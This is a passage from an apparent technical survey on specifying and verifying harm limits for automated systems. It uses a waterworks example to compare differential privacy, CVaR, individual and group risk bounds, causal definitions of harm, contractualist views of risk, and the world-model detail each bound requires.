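P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ S).

Either dataset can take the role of x, so changing one record can neither multiply nor divide the probability of any result by more than e^ε. At ε = 0, changing the record does not affect these probabilities. Larger ε gives weaker protection.

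The definition combines the two approaches to uncertainty from the dispute above. It covers every possible dataset and every person in it, so nobody has to estimate how probable a record is. It uses probabilities only for the program's noise, which the designer chose.

Randomised response, which S. L. Warner proposed in 1965, is a simple example. Suppose the waterworks asks residents whether they have tampered with their water meters. Each resident tells the truth with probability 3/4 and otherwise gives the opposite answer. Somebody who has tampered says yes with probability 3/4, and somebody who hasn't says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. In general, telling the truth with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) gives ε-differential privacy (Gaboardi, Nissim and Purser, 2019, *The Complexity of Verifying Loop-Free Programs as Differentially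 Private*).

The waterworks can still use the survey to estimate how many residents have tampered. If nobody had tampered, about 250 of the 1,000 residents would say yes, and each resident who has tampered raises the expected number by 1/2. If 300 say yes, the best estimate is therefore 2 × (300 − 250) = 100 tamperers, with a standard error of about 27. An answer reveals much less about the person who gave it. If the waterworks initially thought there was a 10% chance that a certain resident had tampered, a yes from that resident raises this to 25%.

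### Repeated questions

The protection weakens if the waterworks repeats the survey and residents randomise their answers again each time. A resident who has tampered is 3 × 3 = 9 times as likely to answer yes twice as one who hasn't, so the total ε is 2 ln 3. Two yes answers raise the waterworks' estimate of the probability that a resident has tampered from 10% to 50%. If a resident answers yes eight times out of ten, the estimate rises to about 99%.

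In general, the values of ε add up. De Medeiros and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that this holds even if the second question is chosen based on the answer to the first. A data holder can therefore set a total privacy budget and stop answering questions when it runs out. Residents could also reuse their first randomised answer, so that repeating the question reveals nothing new.

The same arithmetic applies to groups. Changing the records of a household of five takes five steps between neighbouring datasets, so it can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^(5ε), which is 243 when ε = ln 3. The guarantee can therefore be weak when several people's data reveal the same secret, even if it is strong for each person.

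### A limit on influence, not on harm

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the probabilities of a program's outputs, but it does not limit the harm those outputs lead to. For example, if a differentially private survey shows that water-meter tampering is common, a town may raise everyone's water bills, including those of honest residents. Differential privacy permits this because the town would probably have made the same decision if any one resident had answered differently.

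Differential privacy limits how much a resident's own record can add to the harm. If the harm to resident i depends only on what the program publishes, replacing her record can multiply her expected harm by at most e^ε. With ε = ln 3, a risk of 0.001 can rise to at most 0.003. But the guarantee does not ensure that the original risk was acceptable, which is the purpose of the constraint E[h_i] ≤ ρ. For example, a waterworks that always injures the occupant of the same house, whatever the records contain, satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.

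The relation to the individual bounds is closer if we count the exposure of a record as the harm. This requires a weaker version of the guarantee, called (ε, δ)-differential privacy or approximate differential privacy:

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ.

De Medeiros and colleagues warn that a program can satisfy this and still release the entire database with probability δ. That is the privacy equivalent of the stuck valve, and the other three policies have equivalents too:

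| Equivalent of policy | What the program publishes | Smallest δ with ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | each record independently, with probability 0.001 | 0.001 |
| B | always the record of one particular resident | 1 |
| C | all records with probability 0.001, otherwise nothing | 0.001 |
| D | one record, drawn at random | 0.001 |

These are the same numbers as for the individual risk bound, and a limit of 0.01 on δ again rejects only the equivalent of B. The original definition, called pure differential privacy, sets δ = 0. All four programs fail it for every finite ε, because each might publish a record that it could not have published if the resident's data had been different. All four policies likewise fail the individual worst-case bound.

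### Privacy on average

Other measures of privacy average over people. Quantitative information flow, for example, uses entropy to measure how much a program's output reveals about secret data. Gaboardi and colleagues cite a proof that a bound on pure differential privacy implies a bound on this quantity, and Bun and colleagues point out that the reverse is false.

Suppose one resident in a thousand has a rare disease and a program publishes everybody's exact status. The average mutual information per resident is only about 0.011 bits, because almost everyone was already very likely to be healthy. Randomised response with 3/4 truthful answers, used on a question that divides the town evenly, reveals about 0.19 bits per resident. The average therefore makes exact publication look much safer, even though it completely exposes the residents with the disease and no finite ε would permit it.

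Some averages avoid this weakness. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, a popular variant, limits what de Medeiros and colleagues describe as the expected privacy loss. This average is taken over the program's random outputs, and the limit must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so one person's exposure cannot be hidden by averaging it with other people's.

### Official statistics without noise

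The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the detailed 2020 census data that states use to draw voting districts, but not for the state population totals. In June 2026, the Commerce Department banned the bureau from adding noise to its statistics. Desfontaines reproduces the order in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. The order makes coarsening (publishing less detail) the preferred method and permits suppression as a last resort.

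Coarsening alone cannot provide differential privacy. A program without randomness produces each output with probability 0 or 1, so it satisfies the definition only if changing a record never changes the output. If the bureau rounds counts to the nearest ten, adding one person can raise a count from 14 to 15 and the published figure from 10 to 20.

The department argues that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in its statistics. Critics fear the bureau will now have to withhold data on small places, such as counties with a couple of hundred people, according to Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

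### Verifying differential privacy

Checking whether an arbitrary program is differentially private is hard, even though the verifier needs no model of the outside world. How hard depends on what the program may contain:

| Program | Complexity of checking ε-differential privacy |
|---|---|
| finite data, no loops | coNP^#P-complete |
| finite data, with loops | PSPACE-complete |
| unbounded data, with loops | undecidable in general |

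Gaboardi and colleagues proved the result for programs without loops. Two neighbouring datasets and an output show that such a program is not private if the output's probabilities on the two datasets are too far apart. Computing these probabilities requires counting the sequences of coin flips that lead to the output, and there are 2^m possible sequences of m flips. The class coNP^#P contains problems for which a counterexample is easy to check if the checking algorithm can get each count of this kind in a single step.

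Their hardness proof uses randomised response. Given a logical formula with two groups of variables, they build a program that picks all the variables' values at random. The program publishes the first group's values and a secret bit flipped with probability (1 − q)/2. Here q is the fraction of settings of the second group that make the formula true, given the published values. The flip probability is at least 1/4 exactly when q is at most 1/2. The program is therefore ln 3-differentially private only if q is at most 1/2 for every setting of the first group, and deciding this is already known to be coNP^#P-complete.

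Gaboardi and colleagues show that even estimating ε or δ to a given accuracy is both NP-hard and coNP-hard. For programs with loops, Bun and colleagues find that it is PSPACE-hard just to distinguish a perfectly private program from one that fails a fixed, weaker guarantee.

Barthe, Chadha and colleagues (2019) proved in *Deciding Differential Privacy for Programs with Finite Inputs and Outputs* that no algorithm can determine, for every program that uses unbounded data, whether it is differentially private. This holds even for programs with one yes-or-no input and one yes-or-no output. They also found a useful class of programs for which the problem is decidable. These programs may draw real-valued noise, but the noise can affect the output only by influencing which branch the program takes. Their tool, DiPC, either proves privacy for all values of ε or returns a counterexample. It gave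 correct answers on private and faulty versions of the sparse vector technique, a method for finding which of many statistics exceed a threshold. Researchers had previously published several incorrect versions of this technique.

Programmers can avoid the general problem by writing a program together with its proof. Because privacy losses add up and processing an output further cannot weaken the guarantee, they can prove small components private and combine them. De Medeiros and colleagues built SampCert, a library with more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Amazon Web Services uses SampCert's algorithms. Rounding errors in ordinary floating-point noise have caused serious privacy breaches, so SampCert also verifies the code that generates the noise and uses exact arithmetic to avoid these errors.

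Some researchers now publish computer-checked proofs alongside new methods. *Pure-DP Statistical Query Release at the Conjectured Square-Root Rate* (2026) includes Lean proofs that its method is private and that its expected error stays below a stated limit. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) extends such work to a variant of differential privacy with continuous noise. It also covers the rule for combining several programs, which an earlier Lean formalization of the underlying mathematics left out.

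## Adding up harm across people and across outcomes

A specification that limits harm with a single number has to aggregate harm twice, once over the 1,000 residents and once over all possible outcomes. If both steps use sums or averages, the order makes no difference, so E[H] equals the sum of the residents' expected harms. The order matters when one step uses the worst case.

Suppose the town wants to limit the harm to its worst-off resident. Policy D injures one resident chosen at random. If we average over outcomes first, every resident has an expected harm of 0.001, so the largest expected harm is also 0.001. If we first find the worst-off resident in each outcome, that person's harm is always 1, so the average over outcomes is also 1.

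| Policy | Average over outcomes, then take the worst-off person | Take the worst-off person in each outcome, then average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.632 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| D | 0.001 | 1 |

The right-hand figure is always at least as high as the left-hand one, because nobody's harm in an outcome can exceed that of the worst-off person. In the town, it equals the probability that at least one person is injured. A limit of 0.01 on "harm to the worst-off" could therefore reject only Policy B or accept only Policy C, depending on which figure it limits.

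### The worst-off group

We can also apply CVaR to people instead of outcomes. Let G_m be the average expected harm of the m residents with the highest expected harm. This is the CVaR formula with the fraction m/1,000 in place of the tail mass α. G_1000 is the average over the whole town, and G_1 is the largest individual risk. For Policy B, G_1000 is 0.001, G_10 is 0.1 and G_1 is 1. For the other three policies, G_m is 0.001 for every m because everyone faces the same risk.

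A limit on G_m therefore falls between the expected-harm bound and the individual risk bound. If the town requires G_10 ≤ 0.01, a single resident's risk can reach 0.1, but only if nobody else faces any risk.

The limit is easy to add to the linear program for expected harm, and it doesn't require a separate constraint for each of the more than 10^23 possible groups of ten. As with CVaR over outcomes, G_m is the minimum over t of t + (1/m) Σ max(E[h_i] − t, 0). The program needs one extra variable for t and one for each resident's excess over t, and all the conditions remain linear.

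Research on fairness in machine learning uses the same idea, with prediction errors in place of injuries. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, a 2022 survey, warns that training a model to minimize its average error may produce very uneven performance across subgroups. Developers often don't know who belongs to which subgroup, but *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) gives a bound that doesn't require this knowledge. If every group makes up at least a certain fraction of the data, no group's average error can exceed the average error over that fraction of the data with the largest errors. In the town, G_10 likewise bounds the average expected harm of every group of ten or more, whether its members share a street, an age or a disease.

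*Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) points out that minimizing the average of the largest errors ignores everyone whose error is below the threshold, so training may leave those errors needlessly high. The paper adjusts the objective to avoid this. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) applies CVaR to differences in how a model treats groups, taking group sizes into account. The resulting requirement is more lenient than a limit on every group's difference, but approaches that limit as the tail mass shrinks.

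The largest errors in a dataset may reflect bad luck as well as bad treatment. After one year, the town's records would show a single injury under either Policy B or Policy D. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) deals with this by first averaging over outcomes to estimate the expected error for people with given characteristics, and then looking for the worst-off subpopulation.

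### Three ways to take the worst one per cent

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) distinguishes three ways to apply CVaR when a system handles many cases with uncertain results. In the town, they give very different answers for a tail of one per cent:

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR over all pairs of a resident and an outcome | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
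| CVaR over outcomes for each resident, averaged over residents | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected harm of each resident, averaged over the worst-off ten (G_10) | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Under every policy, a resident chosen at random has a 0.001 chance of injury, so CVaR over all pairs is always 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1. Averaging the residents' own CVaRs makes Policy B look a hundred times safer than the others, because the known victim's CVaR of 1 is averaged with 999 neighbours' CVaRs of 0. The paper rejects this average because it lets some people's low risk offset others' high risk. It prefers CVaR over all pairs, arguing that safety-critical applications need large errors to be rare across the whole population, wherever they come from. That may suit a medical classifier, but it gives all four of the town's policies the same score. G_10 identifies the known victim but not the stuck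 valve.

*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) applies a risk measure to each component of a classifier's error, then combines the results with a separately chosen second measure, such as a mixture of the mean and CVaR. A specification could likewise use separately chosen measures to combine harm across residents and across outcomes.

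### What counts as harm to a person

All these measures take h_i as given. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining harm with causal models, in which equations describe how some variables determine others. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) give such a definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. Under their definition, an action harms a person if it leaves them below a default level of well-being and if taking it rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

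A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), which they expanded in 2026, measures the amount. If u is the person's actual well-being, u₀ the default and u′ their well-being under the alternative, then

harm = max(0, min(u₀, u′) − u),

using whichever alternative gives the largest result. Suppose normal health has a value of 1, which is the default, and a dose of chemicals leaves a resident at 0.4. If the best alternative would have left her at 0.7, the harm is 0.3. If it would have improved her health to 1.2, the harm is only 0.6, because missing out on better-than-normal health is not a harm. Harm is never negative, as the individual bounds require.

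The definition's test for causation allows us to hold some actual facts fixed when we ask what would have happened otherwise. In one example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy. The refugees would have died anyway, but it seems clear that the drone harmed them. The test can reflect this if we hold fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody, because without the bomb the refugees would then have survived.

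The choice of default well-being can reverse a decision. Suppose a patient can stay on medication, with a well-being of 0.5, or have surgery that restores it to 1 but has a small probability p of killing the patient, which counts as a well-being of 0. If the default is 1, the medication causes a harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of p, so surgery is less harmful. If the default is 0.5 because the patient has got used to the medication, the medication causes no harm and the surgery an expected harm of 0.5p, so the medication is less harmful.

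Richens, Beard and Thompson, who also define harm causally, compare each action with a default action, which in medicine is no treatment. Beckers and colleagues object that, by this definition, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. The same objection seems to apply to Ammann's example specification, which limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. A waterworks that left the water untreated would meet this specification even if half the town fell ill.

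### Weighted probabilities

*Quantifying Harm* also argues that expected harm can lead to unreasonable conclusions. In one example, a carmaker must choose a speed for its driverless cars. The chance of a fatal accident is one in a million per trip at the speed limit, and half that at 80% of the limit. A quick trip is worth 1, a slower one 0.9 and death −1,000,000. With a default of 1, expected harm is about 0.5 for the faster car, counting only deaths that driving slower would have prevented, and 0.1 for the slower car. Expected harm therefore favors the slower car, but most people prefer the faster one even when they know the figures.

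Beckers and colleagues explain this by replacing each probability p with a weight w(p). If people treat a probability of one in two million as zero, the faster car has a weighted harm of zero, so they prefer it. People may also overweight small probabilities. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, for example, many Americans drove instead of flying, and road deaths rose.

The paper uses the same idea to resolve a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. One premature death seems worse than five million headaches. Five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death seems worse than one death. But five million headaches seem worse than five million people running that risk by driving to buy headache pills, so the three rankings form a cycle. Beckers and colleagues reply that the risk comes from poisonous gas when Norcross compares it with a single death, but from driving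 when he compares it with headaches. People overweight an unfamiliar danger like gas and ignore the familiar danger of driving.

This describes how people react, but a safety specification that ignored small probabilities would miss the disasters it is supposed to prevent. It would also let someone make any policy pass by describing the world in more detail, because *Quantifying Harm* applies w separately to each context, meaning a complete setting of the background facts. If w maps every probability below one in a million to zero, a model with ten million equally likely contexts has a weighted harm of zero under every policy.

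Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, avoid that problem by applying a weighting function w to each person's total probability of harm, p_i. They look for the distribution of a fixed expected harm that minimizes the sum of w(p_i). The function overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones, so spreading a risk thinly over many people increases the sum. For one unit of expected harm and a standard weighting function, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a) with a between 0 and 1, they prove that the sum is lowest when two people each face a probability of 0.5.

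With a = 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.87 when two people share the risk, 1 for Policy B, and about 72 for Policies A, C and D, which give everyone a risk of 0.001. A lottery among all the residents therefore scores far worse than one certain victim.

Heidari and colleagues stress that they are interpreting policies, not recommending them. One of their examples is the US military draft, which used to leave men unsure from age 18 to 26 whether they would have to serve, so the authorities concentrated the risk on 20-year-olds. Another is a lethal-injection machine with two operators, in which a computer randomly chose whose syringe to use and then erased the record. If worry is a real harm, however, a world model can include it in h_i directly, without distorting any probabilities.

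### A penalty for singling people out

Beckers and colleagues also consider fairness between groups. They add up the harm to everyone, then add a fixed penalty f if the average harm in any group on a given list exceeds the population's average by more than a margin g. The list might include every group of up to five people.

The town has more than eight trillion such groups, but a group's average harm never exceeds that of its worst-off member, so we only need to check individuals. With g = 0.5 and f = 10, Policy B's score rises from 1 to 11 because its victim's expected harm is 0.999 above the average. The other policies still score 1.

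Because the penalty depends on a difference, a system can avoid it by harming everyone else. Suppose f is 1,000 and the system cannot avoid injuring the known resident. Policy B then scores 1,001. Giving each of the other residents a risk of about 0.5 would reduce the difference to the margin and the score to 500, but would add 499 expected injuries. A smaller f would prevent this, but Beckers and colleagues suggest that f can be large, so that any policy that spares the listed groups ranks above any that doesn't. An absolute cap on each person's risk does not create this incentive.

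### Equal risks and catastrophes

Spreading risk more equally can also conflict with avoiding catastrophes. Keeney (1980) proved this in *Equity and Public Risk* for policies judged by the number of deaths they cause, and an example with two people is enough to show it.

Suppose two policies affect the same two people. The first is certain to kill a particular one of them and spare the other. The second gives each an independent 1/2 chance of death. Expected deaths are 1 under both policies. The second spreads the risk more equally, but it makes the number of deaths uncertain, with a 1/4 probability of none, 1/2 of one and 1/4 of two.

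Let u(k) be the value the town assigns to an outcome with k deaths. If it prefers the independent risks, then

u(0)/4 + u(1)/2 + u(2)/4 > u(1).

Subtracting u(1)/2 from both sides and doubling gives u(1) < [u(0) + u(2)] / 2. The town must therefore be risk-seeking about the death toll, preferring a coin toss that kills both people or neither to the certain death of one. Someone averse to catastrophes prefers the certain death of one, so no function of the death toll can express both attitudes.

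*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* followed up with a survey and found that most respondents were averse to catastrophes. The survey asked people to compare independent risks of 1/N (Policy A in the town example) with the certain death of one person whose identity is still unknown (Policy D). Both policies give everyone the same risk, so a respondent who preferred D wasn't necessarily indifferent to equality.

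The conflict arises because u depends only on the number of deaths, so it ranks Policy B and Policy D equally. If we toss a coin to decide which of the two people dies, each has a risk of 1/2, which is as equal as the independent risks, and the catastrophe is avoided because there is never more than one death. A specification can allow the coin toss by limiting individual risk and total harm separately. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* also separates these concerns, with a utility model that includes the number of deaths, the equality of risks beforehand and the equality of outcomes.

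Equality of outcomes creates another tension, because Policy C achieves it perfectly. Under that policy, either everybody is poisoned or nobody is. In *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, Fishburn (1984) worked out which of six conditions for equality between two people can hold at the same time.

### Complaints about risks and complaints about outcomes

Philosophers disagree about whether the strength of a person's complaint about an action should depend on the risk they faced or on what happened to them. The dispute is sharpest in contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an action is right only if it is justifiable to each person. Under this theory, the strongest complaint determines whether the action is justifiable, however many people have weaker ones.

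Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues for judging complaints by risk. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out his main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves everyone but paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of full health and otherwise fails, so that the child dies.
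- Vaccine 3 keeps 999,000 children healthy and is certain to fail for 1,000 known children.

If complaints depend on outcomes, Vaccine 1 is best, because with either of the others somebody will almost certainly die. Frick prefers Vaccine 2. Suppose full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. Vaccine 2 then has an expected value of 9.99 and Vaccine 1 has a value of 8, so a parent with one child would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true for every child, so we can tell each of them afterwards that we did what was best for them. Vaccine 3 is the worst, because we can't say this to the 1,000 known children. Policy A likewise satisfies the individual risk bound, while Policy B violates it.

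*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* objects that this view cannot explain why the eventual victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation.

Judging by outcomes also has a problem, because it forbids almost everything if a possible injury always counts in full, however unlikely it is. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles which refuse to add up harms would rule out all action if we applied them to ordinary risky conduct. For example, the individual worst-case bound rejects all four policies in the town.

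A milder version discounts the complaint of whoever turns out worst-off by the probability that anyone is harmed. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) tests this on three cases involving 40 million Californians that closely match the town's policies. In Wheel, a roulette wheel determines which one of them dies, as in Policy D. In Guns, each faces an independent one in 40 million risk of death, as in Policy A, and the chance of at least one death is 63%. In Gas, there is a one in 40 million chance that they all die, as in Policy C. Each case has one expected death, but the worst-off person's complaint gets full weight in Wheel, 63% weight in Guns and almost none in Gas. Finding the worst-off person in each outcome first gives these figures, which make Gas, the potential catastrophe, look the most acceptable.

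Steuwer also discusses Victor Tadros's argument about a choice with the same death tolls as Keeney's example: one certain death, or a gamble with a 25% chance of two deaths, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of none. Tadros prefers the gamble because it might harm nobody, and because he denies that two deaths are twice as hard to justify as one. Steuwer replies that a death is just as bad for the second victim as for the first, so the options are equally good.

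Frick's view is harder to defend when a victim's fate is settled but unknown. Rüger imagines that Vaccine 3 is certain to fail for 1,000 children, but the records identifying them have been lost. Each child then has a 0.1% risk as far as anyone knows, so Frick's argument permits the vaccine. Rüger finds it implausible that losing the records could make the vaccine acceptable.

He gives a starker case with 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will either shoot the one person in a weak box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, whose boxes will protect them but leave them disfigured, with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If we can see who is in the weak box, contractualism implies that we should save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 if the villain shoots the person in the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view then implies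 that we should let the person in the weak box die.

Steuwer's solution is to distinguish ignorance from chance. If a hidden genetic trait already determines who will die, that person has a full complaint, even though nobody can identify them. If a physically random wheel will determine who dies, each person has at most a small complaint. Rüger doubts that the moral difference can depend on whether such physical chances exist.

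A specification can make a similar distinction without settling what chance is. Suppose one resident has an unknown sensitivity that makes the water certain to injure them. If the world model assigns each resident a 0.001 probability of being that person, everyone's expected harm is 0.001 and the policy meets the individual risk bound, as Policy D does. If the model instead includes all 1,000 possible identities without assigning them probabilities, the verifier must check each case separately. In each case somebody has an expected harm of 1, so the policy fails. Policy D still passes, because the system makes its random choice during the year and the model can assign probabilities to it. Differential privacy likewise assigns probabilities to the program's own noise but not to the unknown records.

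## Which variables each constraint needs in the world model

A verifier can check a limit only if the world model includes the harms the limit refers to. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract model may be easier to verify but less accurate, so it matters how much detail a limit needs.

The table lists the minimum information needed to check whether each limit is met, whatever numbers the town chooses for that limit. The last column assumes that each of the 1,000 residents suffers at most one injury.

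| Limit | Information needed | Amount in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-harm bound | mean of H | 1 number |
| Chance constraint | distribution of H | 1,000 probabilities |
| CVaR bound | distribution of H | 1,000 probabilities |
| Individual risk bound | mean of each h_i | 1,000 numbers |
| Individual worst-case bound | possible values of each h_i | 1,000 yes-or-no entries |
| Limit on the worst-off people within each outcome | joint distribution of all h_i | up to 2^1000 − 1 probabilities |

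A single chance constraint needs only the probability P(H > k) at its threshold k. Checking the constraint at every threshold requires the whole distribution of H, because any two different distributions give different probabilities for some k. The same is true of CVaR when the tail mass α can vary. The individual worst-case bound needs only the largest harm each person could suffer. If the model has a credal set, every constraint except the worst-case bound needs its inputs for each distribution in the set.

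The last row needs the most because it depends on who is harmed together with whom. If harm is always 0 or 1, the worst-off resident suffers 1 whenever H is at least 1, so the distribution of H is enough to find that person's average harm. This changes when harm comes in degrees. Suppose four residents suffer a total harm of 2 in every outcome, under either of two policies:

- The first policy tosses a coin. On heads, two residents drawn at random suffer 1 each. On tails, all four suffer 0.5.
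- The second policy always causes a harm of 1 to one resident, 0.5 to two others and nothing to the fourth, and draws their roles at random.

Under both policies, each resident suffers 1 with probability 1/4, 0.5 with probability 1/2 and nothing with probability 1/4. The totals are also the same. But the harm to whichever resident is worst off averages 0.75 under the first policy and 1 under the second, so the distributions of H and of every h_i are not enough to tell whether a policy meets this limit.

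Measuring the harms themselves may require further variables. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm, the model has to include actions that the system never takes and record each person's well-being. In one of their examples, a hospital could kidnap Billy and use his organs to save five patients. Five people would live and one would die, so a model that stored only total well-being would not show the harm to Billy.

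### A fixed victim and a random victim

Policy B has a known victim and Policy D has a random one, but a model that stores only totals represents both as H = 1 with probability 1. Any verifier that uses this model must therefore give both policies the same result. To distinguish them, the model needs a variable for each resident's harm, or at least for the harm to the resident at risk.

Heidari and colleagues use a similar example, in which one unit of harm must fall on somebody in a group of 100. It could fall on Bob for certain, on Bob or Chloe after a coin toss, on one of three people with equal probability, or on any of the 100 by lottery. The total harm is 1 in every case, but the highest individual risk is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/100 respectively.

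### Separate accidents and a common accident

A model that stores only individual risks contains the same 1,000 numbers for Policies A, C and D, because every resident has a 0.001 chance of injury under each. It doesn't show that injuries are independent under Policy A, that Policy C injures either everybody or nobody, or that Policy D never injures more than one person.

Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, study how much the distribution of total deaths can vary when each person's risk is fixed. In their smallest example, two people each have a 1/2 chance of death. The probability that both die can be any number s from 0 to 1/2. The probability that neither dies is then also s, and the probability that exactly one dies is 1 − 2s. Independent deaths (Policy A) give s = 1/4, a common accident (Policy C) gives s = 1/2, and drawing one victim (Policy D)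 gives s = 0. If one person is instead certain to die and the other is safe, the total is always one death.

Blanchet and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If we make individual risks more equal by shifting risk from people who face more of it to people who face less, every distribution of total deaths that was possible before remains possible. This is because randomly shuffling who has which role in a policy with unequal risks makes the risks more equal without changing the total in any outcome. Shuffling Policy B, for example, produces Policy D. Equal risks also permit arrangements that unequal risks rule out, such as the common accident.

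A verifier can still use the individual risks to derive an upper bound on the danger to the whole town. In the worst case, injuries coincide as much as the individual risks allow. Blanchet and colleagues show that the highest possible expected excess of H over a whole number t is the sum of all the individual risks except the t largest. Putting this into the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives the highest possible CVaR. At α = 0.01, it is 100 for the individual risks of Policies A, C and D, and 1 for those of Policy B.

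The true CVaR values are 4.4 for A, 100 for C and 1 for D. With a CVaR limit of 10, a verifier given only the individual risks would have to reject all three policies, although A and D meet the limit. It could approve only B, which is certain to injure somebody.

### Protecting individuals through the total

No person's harm is negative, so h_i is never larger than the total, H. Any limit on total harm therefore limits harm to each person. For example, E[h_i] is at most E[H], and if H never exceeds τ, neither does any h_i.

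These limits are often much stricter than necessary. If the town limits only the mean of H, it must require E[H] ≤ 0.001 to guarantee each resident a risk of at most 0.001, because one resident might bear all the harm, as under Policy B. If it knew that everyone faced the same risk, E[H] ≤ 1 would be enough. A limit on the largest possible total can also be too strict. If all 1,000 residents have a stomach upset that counts as 0.01, H is 10, although nobody is seriously hurt.

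The distribution of H sometimes gives a better guarantee about individual risk than its mean does. Under Policy C, the probability that anyone is injured is 0.001, so no resident's risk can be higher than that. A model of totals is therefore enough to prove that Policy C satisfies the individual risk bound of 0.001. Policies A and D also satisfy the bound, but a model of totals is not enough to prove it because somebody is injured in most or all outcomes under those policies.

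A model can also store totals for small groups. Suppose the town has 100 streets with ten residents each, and the model records expected injuries by street. Limiting each street to 0.001 expected injuries guarantees the same limit for every resident and allows up to 0.1 in the whole town, a hundred times as many as a town-wide limit of 0.001 would allow. The model needs only 100 numbers, instead of 1,000 for individual residents.

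### Merging states

The model also needs the variables that determine how harm arises, such as the condition of the valves. Every added variable multiplies the number of states, so modellers merge states whose differences do not affect the answer.

Once the policy is fixed, we can often describe the waterworks as a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its current state. Romanello, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities*, give the conditions under which merging states produces exact results. In ordinary lumping, every state in a merged block must have the same total rate of moving to any given other block. In a model with daily steps, the condition applies to probabilities instead of rates. The merged process is then a Markov chain whatever the initial distribution, and the long-run probability of a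 block is the sum of the long-run probabilities of its states.

Merging all states into one block always meets this condition, but the result is useless because the states cause different amounts of harm. *Symblicit algorithms for optimal strategy synthesis in monotonic Markov decision processes* (2014) therefore also requires merged states to have the same cost. States that meet both requirements are called bisimilar, and merging them preserves measures such as the long-run average cost.

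Whether two states are equally harmful depends on whose harm the model counts. Suppose one valve supplies the north of a town and another supplies the south. Either valve, if stuck, injures residents in its half at the same rate, and a crew takes the same time to free it. If the model counts total harm, we can merge "north valve stuck" and "south valve stuck" into one state. If it counts only the harm to one northern resident, we must keep them separate, because only a stuck north valve endangers her.

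Now suppose the north valve sticks three times as often. The merged model still gives the correct total, since ordinary lumping restricts only the transitions out of a block. But it does not show that northern residents face three times the risk of southern ones. Exact lumping is another condition, which restricts the transitions into each state. It guarantees that all the states in a block are equally probable in the long run, so we can divide the block's probability equally among them. The two stuck states meet this condition only if both valves stick equally often.

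If the crew repairs the north valve faster than the south valve, even ordinary lumping fails. The longer a valve has been stuck, the more likely it is to be the south one, so the chance of a repair tomorrow depends on how long it has been stuck. *Lumpability Abstractions of Rule-based Systems* (2010) points out that a merged process need not be a Markov chain, and that in some models whether it is one depends on the initial distribution.

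Merging states is also possible when the model gives only a range for each probability. Hashemi, Hatefi and Krčál (2014), in *Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs*, merge states of such models while preserving every property expressible in the temporal logic PCTL. Their algorithms take time polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the number of uncertain branches. They report that this number can be small even in large practical models.

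The individual worst-case bound allows much coarser merging. A modeller can merge any states, as long as the merged state keeps every transition of its members and counts as harmful if any member does. The merged model may contain paths that the original does not allow, because a path can enter a merged state through one member and leave through another. Like other impossible transitions, such a path can prevent a proof of the bound, but any proof that succeeds on the merged model still holds for the original.

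Bisimulation metrics measure how far two states are from being equivalent, so states that are nearly equivalent can be merged. Delgrange warns that estimates of the resulting error often assume that the data distribution is fixed or that every state has been explored. In one example, a warehouse robot trained in the main corridor finds a rarely used shortcut. Its model predicts the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklift traffic there.

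### Counting residents

*Efficient Symmetry Reduction and the Use of State Symmetries* (2010) describes counter abstraction, which represents a model with many similar components by storing how many are in each state but not which ones. If each of 1,000 residents is either injured or unharmed, this reduces 2^1000 possible combinations to 1,001 possible counts. If each resident can be healthy, exposed or ill, it reduces about 10^477 combinations to 501,501 possible sets of counts.

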